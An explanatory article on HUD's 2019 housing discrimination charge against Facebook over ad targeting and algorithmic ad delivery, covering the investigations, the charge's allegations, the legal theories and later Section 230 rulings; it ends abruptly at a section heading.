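# HUD's 2019 Fair Housing Act charge against Facebook over ad targeting and delivery

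## How Facebook's housing ads came under federal investigation, 2016 to early 2019

On March 28, 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the federal fair housing law, charged Facebook with housing discrimination. HUD objected to the tools that let advertisers choose who could see a housing ad (targeting) and to the algorithms Facebook used to choose who in that audience would actually see it (delivery). The charge was an administrative accusation, though newspapers often called it a lawsuit, and no court or administrative judge ever ruled on its merits. The Justice Department later took over the matter and settled it in 2022 with the company, by then renamed Meta.

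### What the law forbids, and how HUD enforces it

The Fair Housing Act, which Congress passed in 1968, now bans discrimination in selling, renting and advertising housing based on race, color, religion, sex, disability (which the statute calls "handicap"), familial status or national origin, but not age. Familial status roughly means having children under 18 at home, and it also covers pregnancy.

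The Act's advertising clause makes it illegal to "make, print, or publish" an ad for the sale or rental of a home that indicates a preference or limitation based on one of the seven protected characteristics. The clause applies to publishers as well as landlords. A federal appeals court applied it to newspapers in 1972, as the National Fair Housing Alliance (2018), an umbrella body of local fair housing groups, noted in its own lawsuit against Facebook; a discriminatory ad does more damage when it circulates widely. HUD's regulation under the clause also bars advertisers from selecting "media or locations" that keep part of the market from learning about a home because of a protected characteristic. This matters for online advertising, where an ad's text can be innocent while the discrimination lies entirely in who receives it.

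Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a landlord asks a newspaper to leave an ad out of the copies that go to Black neighborhoods. Disparate impact means following a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. A landlord who advertises only in a local newsletter, in a town where nearly all its readers are white, might face a disparate impact claim. A menu option for excluding Hispanic users may involve disparate treatment. An algorithm that sends ads to the people most likely to click may produce a lopsided audience that nobody requested, and both theories can then apply. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), the court complaint that eventually followed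 HUD's charge, alleges both.

A HUD case starts with a complaint, normally from a person who claims an injury. HUD can also file one itself, called a Secretary-initiated complaint. HUD (2018) described this route as suited to issues of national scope, cases that call for broad public relief, and cases where the department knows of no injured person willing or able to come forward. A complaint is not a finding of liability. HUD notifies the accused party, takes its response and investigates the facts, while seeking a voluntary settlement. If HUD finds reasonable cause to believe that someone violated the Act, it can issue a charge of discrimination. The parties may then settle, HUD may refer the case to the Justice Department, or an administrative judge may decide it.

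### ProPublica's two tests

The Facebook case began with a ProPublica article, *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, published on October 28, 2016. The nonprofit newsroom had bought an ad through Facebook's self-service portal, aimed it at people looking for a home, and excluded users whom Facebook had sorted into African-American, Hispanic and Asian-American "affinity" groups. Facebook approved the ad in 15 minutes.

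Facebook assigned users an "Ethnic Affinity" based on the pages and posts they had liked or engaged with, without asking their race. Its policy manager Steve Satterfield told ProPublica that this affinity was not the same as race. It could still serve as a proxy, meaning data that tracks a protected characteristic closely enough to stand in for it. Satterfield also defended exclusion as ordinary marketing practice. An advertiser might run a campaign in English that excludes the Hispanic group, then compare it with the same campaign in Spanish. Facebook's policies already prohibited using the targeting options to discriminate.

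The ad ProPublica bought was a flawed test of housing law because the Act's advertising clause applies to ads for the sale or rental of a dwelling. As ProPublica acknowledged in a clarification, its ad was placed in Facebook's housing categories but did not offer housing. The National Fair Housing Alliance says that on November 3 it placed an ad for a fictitious apartment, used Facebook's preset options to exclude African-Americans and Hispanics, and ran the ad across the United States for three days with Facebook's approval.

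On November 11, 2016, Facebook's chief privacy officer wrote in *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (Egan, 2016) that policymakers and civil rights leaders feared advertisers could misuse the affinity segments. The company therefore made its first promise, to disable ethnic affinity marketing for any ad that it identified as offering housing, employment or credit. In February 2017 it announced that it had built a system to do this. Advertisers in those three fields who used other categories to include or exclude people would have to "self-certify" that they were complying with anti-discrimination law.

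In November 2017 ProPublica tested Facebook's ad system again, this time with ads for a fictional rental apartment, because the 2016 ad had not been for a home. The reporters repeated the 2016 exclusions and then bought dozens more ads that excluded, among others, Jews, Spanish speakers, Argentine expatriates, mothers with children in high school and users interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad within three minutes, except one excluding people interested in Islam, which it approved after 22. No self-certification screen appeared. The only changes the reporters could find since 2016 were that "Ethnic Affinity" had been renamed "Multicultural Affinity" and moved from the "Demographics" menu to "Behaviors".

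ProPublica targeted one of the 2017 ads by location instead of interests, choosing the Brooklyn ZIP codes where non-Hispanic white people made up more than half of residents. This excluded every majority-minority neighborhood. Facebook's portal displayed a message describing the audience selection as "great", and Facebook approved the ad.

ProPublica deleted each of the 2017 ads as soon as Facebook approved it. The purchases are therefore strong evidence about Facebook's review process, but they do not show how many real landlords excluded anyone or which users would have received the ads.

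Facebook blamed a "technical failure". Its vice president of product management, Ami Vora, said that the system had successfully flagged millions of other ads. ProPublica's *Facebook to Temporarily Block Advertisers From Excluding Audiences by Race* reported that, about a week later, chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg wrote to the Congressional Black Caucus that Facebook was switching off the exclusion of multicultural affinity groups while it studied how advertisers used the tool. This promise went further than the one made in 2016 because it applied to all advertisers and so did not depend on software recognizing housing ads.

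### The fair housing groups sue

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) then copied ProPublica's method on a larger scale. On November 30, 2017, its staff created a Facebook page for a nonexistent company, Metro Boutique Rentals. Over the next three months, they and member groups in New York, Miami and San Antonio submitted dozens of ads for imaginary apartments. At some point during this work, the option to exclude people by race disappeared from the menus, but many other options remained. An ad in Washington on January 3, 2018, went only to men and had an estimated reach of 500,000 people. Other ads excluded "soccer moms", parents of toddlers, or people interested in "Disabled Parking Permit" or in the Spanish-language network Telemundo. Advertisers could also target users with an interest in "no kids".

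On March 27, 2018, the four groups sued Facebook in federal court in Manhattan. They argued that Facebook had written the hundreds of categories advertisers chose from, so it shared responsibility for how advertisers used them. They also argued that online exclusion was worse than the older kind in one respect. A family that a landlord did not want could still come across a newspaper classified or a sign in a window, but Facebook users cannot notice an ad they are never shown. Only one allegation in the National Fair Housing Alliance complaint concerns algorithms. The groups alleged that Facebook suggested audiences to advertisers based on their earlier ads, and that the suggestions included protected categories. Even with these suggestions, the advertiser made the final choice.

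The evidence was less consistent than in 2017. ProPublica (2018) bought its own ads a couple of weeks after the groups' last purchases and encountered self-certification screens for most of them, though it was still able to exclude people interested in Telemundo. The groups had seen such screens only some of the time, and their lead lawyer, Diane Houk, could not explain the difference. She objected that advertisers could still tick the box and lie. Facebook called the suit meritless, and in a separate California case it was already claiming immunity under Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for content that others supply.

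### HUD closes its inquiry and reopens it

HUD had been looking at the same practices, on and off, since the first ProPublica story. Within about a week of that story, a spokeswoman said that the department had "serious concerns" and was in discussions with Facebook, according to ProPublica's *HUD Has 'Serious Concerns' About Facebook's Ethnic Targeting*. The inquiry, then in the last months of the Obama administration, was preliminary, and HUD had filed no complaint.

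HUD ended its preliminary investigation of Facebook not long after the change of government. In March 2018, The New York Times described how it ended, drawing on internal emails and interviews with 20 current and former HUD officials. The report also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *HUD scales back fair housing enforcement under Ben Carson*. It said that aides to Carson, President Trump's housing secretary, told staff to cancel a planned negotiating session with Facebook executives. Anna María Farías then took over as assistant secretary for fair housing and sent Facebook a one-page letter that ended the investigation without giving a reason. The Hill's *Facebook investigated over alleged housing discrimination* dates the end to November 2017, when ProPublica showed that Facebook was still approving the ads.

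At a Senate hearing on April 18, 2018, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, repeatedly asked Carson who had made the decision. Carson first answered that "we jointly agreed", then said that the assistant secretary had decided and that he had given permission. He said of the pending cases that "we didn't really have time to study them" and that HUD had wanted to pull them back to do so. He then disclosed that the Facebook investigation was open again. When Schatz asked whether this was the first anyone had heard of it, Carson replied, "It may well be," according to the transcript in Gizmodo's *Facebook is Under Investigation for Alleged Housing Discrimination (Again)*. A HUD spokesman added that the department had since learned more about Facebook's practices and had made no findings.

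Critics saw the closure as part of a retreat from civil rights enforcement. Gustavo Velasquez, who had held Farías's post under President Obama, told the Times that the administration was "stopping the enforcement" of fair housing law at the worst possible time. HUD's spokesman described the changes as routine recalibration under any new administration.

Carson's account does not easily explain why HUD terminated the Facebook investigation when Farías had put about half a dozen other high-priority investigations on hold "until further notice". A hold is what one would expect from an office that wanted time to read the files. But HUD later returned to the case and used one of its strongest tools, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to leave Facebook alone. Carson revealed the reopening three weeks after the NFHA lawsuit and the Times report, so outside pressure may have contributed,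 though neither he nor HUD said so.

### The complaint of August 2018

HUD filed a Secretary-initiated complaint against Facebook on August 13, 2018, and announced it on August 17. HUD's later charge lists the assistant secretary for fair housing, who had ended the first inquiry, as the formal complainant. Farías said Facebook's use of personal data to help advertisers discriminate was "the same as slamming the door in someone's face."

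HUD rarely filed complaints of this type. It filed two in 2016, when it received more than 8,300 fair housing complaints in all, and one in fiscal year 2017, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD fair housing complaint against Facebook came via a rare source*.

The complaint covered all seven protected characteristics. RealTrends, a real estate trade publication, reproduced its list of what housing advertisers could do on Facebook as of July 24, 2018:

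| Characteristic | Choice open to the advertiser |
|---|---|
| Sex | Show an ad only to men, or only to women |
| Disability | Hide it from users interested in "assistance dog", "mobility scooter" or "deaf culture" |
| Familial status | Hide it from users interested in "child care" or "parenting", or reserve it for users whose children were above a set age |
| Religion | Show it only to users interested in the "Christian Church", "Jesus" or the "Bible" |
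| National origin | Hide it from users interested in "Latin America", "China" or "Somalia", among other places |
| Race and color | Draw a red line around ZIP codes with a minority majority and hide it from the people living there |

HUD relied on geography for its allegations of race and color discrimination, much as ProPublica had in Brooklyn. It probably had little choice, since Facebook had removed the option to exclude people by multicultural affinity some months before.

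Every entry in the table is something an advertiser could choose. One phrase in the complaint does concern delivery. It says Facebook "effectuates the delivery of housing-related ads to certain users and not others" on the basis of their actual or imputed protected traits, a phrase Kelleher (2018) also quoted in *Facebook Ads 'Unlawfully Discriminate' by Race, Gender, and Disability, HUD Complaint Charges*. In context, the phrase more naturally describes Facebook carrying out the advertiser's instructions, because the same sentence begins with tools that "invite advertisers to express unlawful preferences". On its own, it could also describe an algorithm that chooses recipients independently of the advertiser. None of HUD's examples involves Facebook passing over users the advertiser was willing to reach, but HUD called its list non-exhaustive, which left room to add such an allegation later.

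*HUD and DOJ Challenge Facebook's Advertising Platforms Under the Fair Housing Act* (Financial Services Perspectives, 2018) dismissed HUD's complaint as a "me-too" version of the NFHA suit. The theory was much the same, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan filed a statement of interest in the NFHA suit on the day HUD announced its complaint. But HUD's complaint was somewhat broader. The groups behind the suit had based their early 2018 test ads on sex, family, disability and national origin, and HUD added religion and, through ZIP codes, race. HUD also brought a federal investigation, which private plaintiffs could not.

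Facebook replied that discrimination had no place on its platform and that it would keep working with HUD. The following week it said it would remove about 5,000 targeting options, including ones that let advertisers exclude audiences by attributes relating to ethnicity or religion. Facebook said advertisers had used the options legitimately but that reducing the risk of abuse mattered more, and it did not concede any wrongdoing.

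### The settlement of March 2019

On March 19, 2019, Facebook settled with NFHA and its partners, and with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others who had brought claims over job and credit ads. It agreed to build a separate portal for housing, employment and credit ads on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2019) announced that housing advertisers using the portal would no longer be able to target by race, ethnicity, color, national origin, gender, age, religion, family status, disability or sexual orientation. The Fair Housing Act lists fewer characteristics.

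Advertisers would no longer be able to select ZIP codes or any area with a radius of less than 15 miles, which ruled out lines like the one ProPublica had drawn through Brooklyn. Facebook also agreed to change Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble the people on an advertiser's list, such as past customers. The ACLU's *Facebook Settles Civil Rights Cases by Making Sweeping Changes* explained that, for ads in the new portal, the tool would stop considering age, gender, ZIP code and membership in Facebook groups. The four fair housing organizations received a $500,000 credit for educational advertising on Facebook. The changes to the platform were due to take effect in September 2019.

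These terms covered the audiences advertisers could choose. Facebook's algorithms still decided who within an audience saw an ad, and the company agreed only to study and report on algorithmic bias, an obligation that the ACLU (2019) mentioned alongside "more work to be done". The U.S. Department of Justice made the same distinction in 2022, crediting the settlement with some changes to targeting but alleging that Facebook was still using protected characteristics to help determine who received housing ads. HUD was not a party to the settlement, and its own complaint remained open. It issued the charge nine days after the settlement.

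## What HUD charged in March 2019

HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* has seven pages, with 26 numbered paragraphs and a list of the relief HUD wanted. Lawyers in HUD's Office of General Counsel submitted it to the department's administrative law judges on March 28, 2019. At the same time, the head of HUD's systemic investigations office issued the required finding of reasonable cause.

Paragraphs 1 to 6 cover the law and the parties. HUD said Facebook had about 20 percent of online advertising in the United States, with 221 million American users on Facebook and 114 million on Instagram. Paragraphs 7 to 12 describe how Facebook collected "millions of data points" about its users, drew inferences from them and charged advertisers for the ability to act on those inferences. Users supplied a few facts directly, such as name and gender, when they set up a profile. HUD alleged that they disclosed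 most of the rest "unwittingly", through what they and people associated with them did on Facebook and elsewhere.

Paragraph 11 contains the charge's only figure about who saw housing ads. HUD alleged that Facebook's design led to "severely biased" audiences, such as "tens of thousands" of users who were nearly all men or nearly all women. It did not identify the ads or say when they ran, how it had counted the viewers or who had caused the imbalance. The word "nearly" suggests that the advertiser had not simply excluded one sex and that an algorithm may have skewed the audience, but an advertiser could also get such an audience by choosing interests that few women share. HUD gave no figure for race, religion or the other protected characteristics.

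HUD had more evidence than it disclosed, at least about targeting. The U.S. Department of Justice later revealed that HUD had tested Ads Manager, Facebook's tool for placing ads, and had been able to exclude women, users with an African American "multicultural affinity" and users interested in Islam without a warning from Facebook. Such tests can show which audiences an advertiser could select, but not which users in those audiences Facebook's algorithms would have shown the ad to.

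### Targeting (paragraphs 13 to 16)

In paragraph 13, HUD named the two audiences that result from targeting and delivery. The advertiser defines the "eligible audience" by specifying attributes that viewers must or must not have. Facebook then chooses which of those users are shown the ad, and they form the "actual audience".

According to paragraph 14 of the charge, advertisers could use a toggle button to exclude men or women, a search box to exclude people who did not speak a particular language, and a map tool to exclude everyone living in an area by drawing a red line around it. Route Fifty's *Behind HUD's Housing Discrimination Charges Against Facebook* (2019) called this an updated form of redlining, the practice of marking off minority neighborhoods and denying them loans or other services.

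Advertisers could also choose from "hundreds of thousands of attributes" through menus and search boxes. They could exclude "women in the workforce", "foreigners" or "Puerto Rico Islanders", or people interested in "accessibility", "Hijab Fashion" or "Hispanic Culture". They could also show an ad only to users whom Facebook had classified as "Christian" or "Childfree".

Much of this repeated HUD's August 2018 complaint. On the day of the charge, the ACLU said its recent settlement with Facebook would address many of the practices HUD had named. HUD wrote that Facebook "has provided" and "has offered" these tools, wording that covers past conduct whether or not Facebook still offered them.

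Paragraph 15 describes Custom Audiences, which let an advertiser include or exclude a list of specific people. The advertiser can upload its customers' personal details, or have Facebook compile a list of people who have visited the advertiser's website, used its app or otherwise engaged with it. HUD did not allege that Facebook used protected characteristics to compile these lists. The lists matter mainly as the starting point for Lookalike Audiences, which paragraph 16 describes.

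For a Lookalike Audience, the advertiser picks a Custom Audience that represents its "best existing customers". Facebook finds other users who share "common qualities" with those customers, and these users become the eligible audience. HUD alleged that Facebook considered "sex and close proxies for the other protected classes" in finding similar users. If so, a landlord whose tenants are nearly all white could end up with a mostly white audience without selecting any attributes. HUD added that Facebook "alone, not the advertiser," decided who was in the new audience. Its case against Facebook's algorithms therefore begins in the targeting phase.

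### Delivery (paragraphs 17 to 20)

HUD alleged in paragraph 17 that Facebook chose an ad's actual audience largely by predicting how likely each eligible user was to respond. The predictions drew on data about the user, the user's friends and associates, and other users whom Facebook considered similar. HUD said that Facebook considered sex and close proxies for the other protected characteristics here too, and that Facebook alone chose the audience.

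HUD made a stronger allegation about sex than about the other protected characteristics. It claimed that Facebook used sex directly and used proxies for race, color, religion, disability, familial status and national origin. Such proxies "can include" the pages a person visits, the apps they have, where they go during the day and what they buy online or offline. HUD did not say which of these the algorithms relied on for housing ads or how closely any of them tracked a protected characteristic.

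Paragraph 18 concerns price. Facebook charged different amounts to show the same ad to different users, depending largely on how likely it thought each user was to interact with the ad. HUD alleged that sex and the same proxies also went into this calculation, and that the price differences helped determine which users saw which ads. It quoted a September 2016 copy of a Facebook help page, which told advertisers that "if there are more and cheaper opportunities among men than women", Facebook would automatically spend more of the budget on men.

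In paragraph 19, HUD alleged that Facebook's ad delivery system "prevents" advertisers from reaching a broad audience when they want one. Even if an advertiser targets broadly, the ad will not be shown to a diverse audience if the system rates one group as most likely to engage with it. If the advertiser then targets the missing group specifically, the system still will not deliver the ad to that group and may not deliver it at all.

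The mechanism behind these claims is an auction, which HUD did not explain. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes the steps. When a user scrolls toward a space for an ad, the system gathers the ads whose advertisers have included that user in their audience. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by the "estimated action rate", the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, and also takes the ad's quality into account. The ad with the highest total value wins the space. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) reports that Facebook described its auction in similar terms in 2019. The paper adds that many advertisers set only a budget and leave Facebook to place the bids, and that ad platforms may also adjust the process to spread a budget over time or avoid showing one advertiser's ads repeatedly.

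An invented example shows how a lopsided audience can result. Suppose a landlord bids $10 a click for an apartment ad and lets every adult in the city see it. Leaving ad quality aside, an ad's score is the bid times the predicted click rate. The algorithm predicts that 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click, so the ad scores $0.20 for men and $0.10 for women. If the one rival ad, for something else, scores $0.15 for everybody, the apartment ad is shown only to men.

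| | Shown to a man | Shown to a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's bid per click | $10 | $10 |
| Predicted click rate | 2% | 1% |
| Apartment ad's score | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Rival ad's score | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Winner | Apartment ad | Rival ad |

Only men see the apartment ad, although the landlord excluded nobody. If the landlord notices and restricts the ad to women, the ad loses every auction and nobody sees it, which is the outcome HUD described at the end of paragraph 19. Real predictions vary from person to person, so one would normally expect a skewed audience rather than an all-male one.

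The example also suggests that HUD overstated two points. The landlord can reach women by bidding more than $15 a click, so the system makes a broad audience expensive but doesn't rule it out. HUD wrote later in paragraph 19 that the system "generally" will not deliver an ad to people unlikely to engage with it, which is more defensible than "prevents". HUD also alleged in paragraph 18 that Facebook "alone sets the price", but the price in an auction also depends on what other advertisers will pay. Suppose the algorithm predicted a 2 percent click rate for both sexes, but advertisers of other products competed harder for women and the rival ad scored $0.25 with them. The apartment ad would again reach only men, even though predicted interest was the same for both sexes. Ali and colleagues treat this kind of market effect as a separate possible cause of skew. Facebook designed the auction,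 so HUD could still hold it responsible for the outcome, but the cause would differ from the one HUD emphasized.

Paragraph 20 contains HUD's broadest claim about machine learning. Facebook combined data from its own platforms with data about users' behavior on other websites and offline, then grouped users to predict their responses to an ad. HUD alleged that in doing so, Facebook "inevitably recreates groupings defined by their protected class". As support, HUD cited Facebook's Audience Insights tool, which showed that the pages users liked most "vary sharply" by protected class. HUD argued that if Facebook groups people who like similar pages and presumes that they share an interest or disinterest in housing ads, its methods "function just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users".

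The first step of this argument is plausible. If liked pages differ by religion or national origin, a model trained on likes has access to information about both, even without fields for them. But we can't infer from those differences how much the predictions for a given housing ad depended on them, or how large a skew followed. "Inevitably" is stronger than the evidence in the charge supports. In its press release announcing the charge, HUD (2019) wrote only that Facebook "may recreate" such groupings.

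The charge accused Facebook of discriminating through its own decisions, including when the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. This was a new accusation from the government, as HUD's 2018 complaint had given only examples of choices open to advertisers. Private lawyers had already made this argument about delivery algorithms in a case over alleged age discrimination. Peter Romer-Friedman, who worked on several of the cases Facebook had just settled, told ProPublica that HUD was making "the same exact point that we've been making for nearly a year."

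HUD's leaders presented the charge as applying an old law. Housing secretary Ben Carson said that using a computer to limit someone's housing choices "can be just as discriminatory as slamming a door in someone's face", a comparison HUD had also made in August 2018. General Counsel Paul Compton addressed the delivery claim more directly, saying that an "opaque and complex" process did not exempt Facebook "from our scrutiny and the law of the land".

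### The provisions HUD invoked

HUD charged Facebook under four subsections of section 804 of the Act (codified as *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*) and under HUD's own advertising rule. Subsections (a) and (b) do not mention disability, so HUD needed subsection (f) to make the same two claims for disabled people. Subsection (c), on advertising, covers all seven protected characteristics by itself.

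HUD began each legal allegation with "As described above" without specifying which facts supported it, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Provision and paragraph of the charge | What it prohibits | Allegations that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| 804(a) and (f)(1), paragraph 21 | Making a home unavailable to someone | Targeting or delivery that keeps users from learning of a home |
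| 804(b) and (f)(2), paragraph 22 | Discriminating in the terms of a sale or rental, or in related services | Ad delivery as a housing service that some users do not get |
| 804(c), paragraph 23 | Publishing a housing ad that indicates a preference or limitation | Exclusion menus, and Facebook's own selection of viewers |
| Advertising rule, paragraph 24 | Selecting media or locations that deny people information about housing | The map tool, Lookalike Audiences and delivery |
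| Advertising rule, paragraph 25 | Refusing to publish housing ads | Failing to deliver an ad to a group the advertiser asked for |
| Advertising rule, paragraph 26 | Requiring different charges or terms for housing ads | Prices that differ by user |

Some of these claims fit Facebook's conduct better than others. The claim under 804(a) depends on the words "otherwise make unavailable or deny", because nobody at Facebook refused to rent anyone an apartment. HUD reads those words broadly in its rules, *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). Its examples include an agent who refuses "to take or to show listings of dwellings in certain areas" because of race, which is fairly close to withholding an ad. A defendant could respond that the apartment was still available to anyone who found it some other way.

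Subsection (c) raises a different problem because it requires an ad to "indicate" a preference, and a neutral ad does not obviously indicate anything to people who never receive it. The rule on media and locations helps HUD because it treats the choice of where an ad appears as part of the discrimination.

The claim under 804(b) looks like the weakest. That subsection mainly covers the terms on which people buy or rent, and the charge contains no example of a user who received worse terms. The Justice Department later left 804(b) out of its own complaint. The pricing claim in paragraph 26 is also unusual, because advertisers, rather than the home seekers the Act is meant to protect, pay the different prices. HUD seems to have reasoned that the price differences also harm home seekers, because advertisers' budgets flow to whichever users are cheaper to reach.

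HUD counted mortgage ads among the housing-related ads on Facebook but did not charge the company under section 805, which covers discrimination in home loans. Section 804(c) applies to ads "with respect to the sale or rental of a dwelling", and it is debatable whether a lender's ad qualifies.

### Intent or effect

HUD alleged that Facebook discriminated "because of" the protected characteristics. This is the statute's wording, and it leaves open whether HUD was alleging disparate treatment or disparate impact. The term "disparate impact" does not appear in the charge, and HUD did not accuse Facebook of wanting to keep any group out of any home.

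The allegation about sex comes closest to disparate treatment. If an algorithm takes a user's sex as an input and shows women fewer housing ads as a result, Facebook has treated people differently by sex, and arguing that the purpose was only to predict clicks is usually a weak defense. The proxies are harder to classify. An algorithm might show an ad less often to people who like a hijab fashion page because few of them have clicked on similar ads. Whether that is different treatment because of religion depends on how closely liking the page correlates with religion and on what Facebook knew about that correlation.

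HUD's comparison with "an advertiser who intentionally targets" does not settle whether the algorithm's ad delivery was intentional discrimination, because the comparison is about results, which disparate impact law exists to address. An advertiser who excludes people interested in Hispanic culture selects them for that interest, while an algorithm that passes over people unlikely to click may exclude many of the same people but selects them by their likelihood of clicking.

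HUD could have based its charge on discriminatory effect alone. The Supreme Court had confirmed in 2015 that the Act allows such disparate impact claims. Under HUD's rules at the time, a practice's discriminatory effect could establish the violations they listed, "even if not motivated by discriminatory intent". Facebook could have tried to defend against such a claim by arguing that its delivery system served a legitimate interest.

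HUD gave no reason for leaving the term out. It may have been reluctant to rely openly on a standard it was reconsidering. In June 2018, the department had asked for comments on changing its disparate impact rule, and it proposed a new version in August 2019, five months after the charge (HUD, 2026). The omission did not bind the Justice Department, which pleaded both theories in 2022.

The targeting claims also raised the question of whose conduct was at issue, since the advertiser chose whom to exclude. Section 100.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes a person directly liable for failing to stop a third party's discrimination if that person knew or should have known about it and had the power to correct it. Facebook would have had difficulty claiming ignorance after two years of press reports about its targeting menus. HUD did not cite this rule, and instead charged that Facebook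 itself had discriminated through both targeting and delivery.

### The relief HUD wanted

HUD asked for an order that would:

- declare that Facebook's practices violated the Act;
- forbid Facebook and those acting with it from discriminating in any aspect of the sale, rental, use or advertising of housing;
- require Facebook's agents and employees to attend fair housing training at the company's expense;
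- award damages to fully compensate anyone harmed;
- impose the maximum civil penalty for each violation;
- grant any other appropriate relief.

HUD did not name a sum, say how many violations it alleged or identify anyone who had missed out on a home. PBS's *Facebook faces charges of housing discrimination for targeted ads* (2019) reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars, but the greater threat was to Facebook's business model, which depended on showing ads to some people and not others.

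The injunction mattered most for that business model, but it was also the vaguest item. HUD did not say whether Facebook should stop using sex as an input, remove the proxies, change the auction or aim for a particular mix of viewers. These remedies are quite different. In the invented example, hiding users' sex from the algorithm would change little if it still predicted fewer clicks from women based on their other data. Compton acknowledged that the remedies still had to be worked out, saying that "fashioning appropriate remedies and the rules of the road" was a priority for HUD.

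An administrative law judge would hear the case unless HUD or Facebook chose to move it to federal district court, a step called election. Either forum could award damages and order changes to the platform. A federal judge could also award punitive damages.

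## Facebook's defence and the evidence on its ad delivery

On the day of the charge, Facebook said it was surprised because it had been working with HUD and had taken "significant steps" to prevent discrimination in ads. According to Axios' *HUD files charges against Facebook over ad discrimination*, people familiar with the talks said the two sides had been close to settling. They thought HUD might have wanted to look assertive before Carson's appearances in Congress the following week.

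Facebook argued that advertisers chose who saw their ads and that Section 230 protected the platform. It also said that HUD had no evidence against its algorithms and had demanded user data without agreeing to protect it.

### Section 230 and the advertiser's choice

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of other people's information, but this protection does not cover content that the service is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing. Most of the legal argument over Facebook's ads is about that exception.

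Facebook relied on Section 230 in 2018, when it asked the court to dismiss the NFHA suit. The strongest form of the defense is that the landlord writes the ad and picks the audience, using menus that Facebook offers to sellers of every kind of product. On this view, a maternity clothes shop has a good reason to exclude men, and the same choice is unlawful only when a landlord makes it, so the illegality comes from the landlord. Facebook also compared its tools to older media, in which a sporting goods store can buy space in the sports section. In *Onuoha v. Facebook*, a similar suit in California, it argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads."

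Reason (2018) argued that if Facebook lost the protection, it might stop selling housing ads altogether, because policing every one for anything that might look discriminatory would be too burdensome.

Federal prosecutors answered Facebook in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2018), which HUD's lawyers also signed, and relied on two earlier fair housing cases. Craigslist had won immunity because it let anyone post anything and did not classify its users. Roommates.com had lost part of its immunity because it made users state the sex and family status they wanted in a roommate, then used the answers to decide who saw which listings. It kept its immunity for a text box where users could write whatever they liked. The court asked whether a website "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content.

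The prosecutors argued that Facebook was closer to Roommates.com because Facebook had sorted users into categories by mining their data, offered those categories to landlords, and delivered ads according to them. They also rejected the newspaper comparison, arguing that anyone can pick up the sports section.

Facebook's best response is that Roommates.com required its users to answer the discriminatory questions, while Facebook never required landlords to exclude anyone. Techdirt's *If We're Going To Talk About Discrimination In Online Ads* (2021) reads the case in a way that helps Facebook, saying that a platform must do more than give users the opportunity to express something illegal.

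The prosecutors' argument about delivery was narrower than the charge HUD issued seven months later. They objected to Facebook delivering ads to audiences that advertisers had already restricted, and did not discuss landlords who excluded nobody. In a brief filed in the Onuoha case, *Section 230 should not fully immunize Facebook's Ad Platform*, Rieke, Koepke and Bogen, however, argued that Facebook made its own delivery decisions based on protected status.

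The NFHA suit settled without a ruling on immunity, but other courts have since considered the defence. The trial judge in the housing case *Vargas v. Facebook* accepted it. MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Discrimination Claims Over Former Ad-Targeting Options* quotes him as finding that use of the tools was "neither mandated nor inherently discriminatory". The Ninth Circuit disagreed, two to one, in *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2023). The majority held that the plaintiffs were suing Facebook as a "co-developer" of content. Eric Goldman's blog post *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling* criticised that phrase as an invitation to further exceptions. The decision is unpublished and does not bind other courts.

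In September 2023, the California Court of Appeal also rejected immunity in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc*, where the plaintiff claimed that women and older people had been denied equal access to insurance ads. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Court Rules Meta Advertising Lawsuit Can Continue* explains that the court relied on Meta requiring users to disclose their age and gender and then letting insurers target by both. The plaintiff had also complained about the delivery algorithm. Goldman, a law professor, objected in a 2023 blog post, *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, that the court had treated publishing an ad like selling the product.

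The ruling closest to HUD's delivery claim came in July 2025, in a case about education ads. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads toward Black users and public university ads toward white users. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the D.C. Superior Court called the discrimination claim "archetypal" and let the suit proceed. Meta invoked Section 230 there too, and the Equal Rights Center's *Behind the Scenes* reports that the judge found none of Meta's arguments persuasive.

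All these plaintiffs won at an early stage, when a judge assumes the allegations are true. Meta has had some success since. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two March 2026 rulings on scam ads. Meta was denied immunity where its AI had allegedly helped write the ads, but won it where the plaintiffs had focused on algorithmic amplification.

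The amplification ruling helps Meta but doesn't settle the housing question. A scam ad is unlawful before any algorithm delivers it. If a landlord places an ordinary ad and excludes nobody, the only possible wrong is Facebook's own choice of recipients, and there is no unlawful third-party content for Section 230 to protect. However, publishers also choose their audiences, and the Fair Housing Act's advertising clause forbids people to "publish" certain ads. Meta made a similar argument to the highest court in Massachusetts, in a case about addictive design. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* notes that the court found some support in earlier cases for treating the choice of "to whom to publish" as a publisher's decision. The court still ruled against Meta in April 2026.

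None of these rulings decided whether Section 230 covers the delivery of a housing ad whose advertiser wanted to reach everyone. An appeals court may not decide this soon. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it could not hear Meta's appeal until the trial court had finished with the case, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

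### "No evidence"

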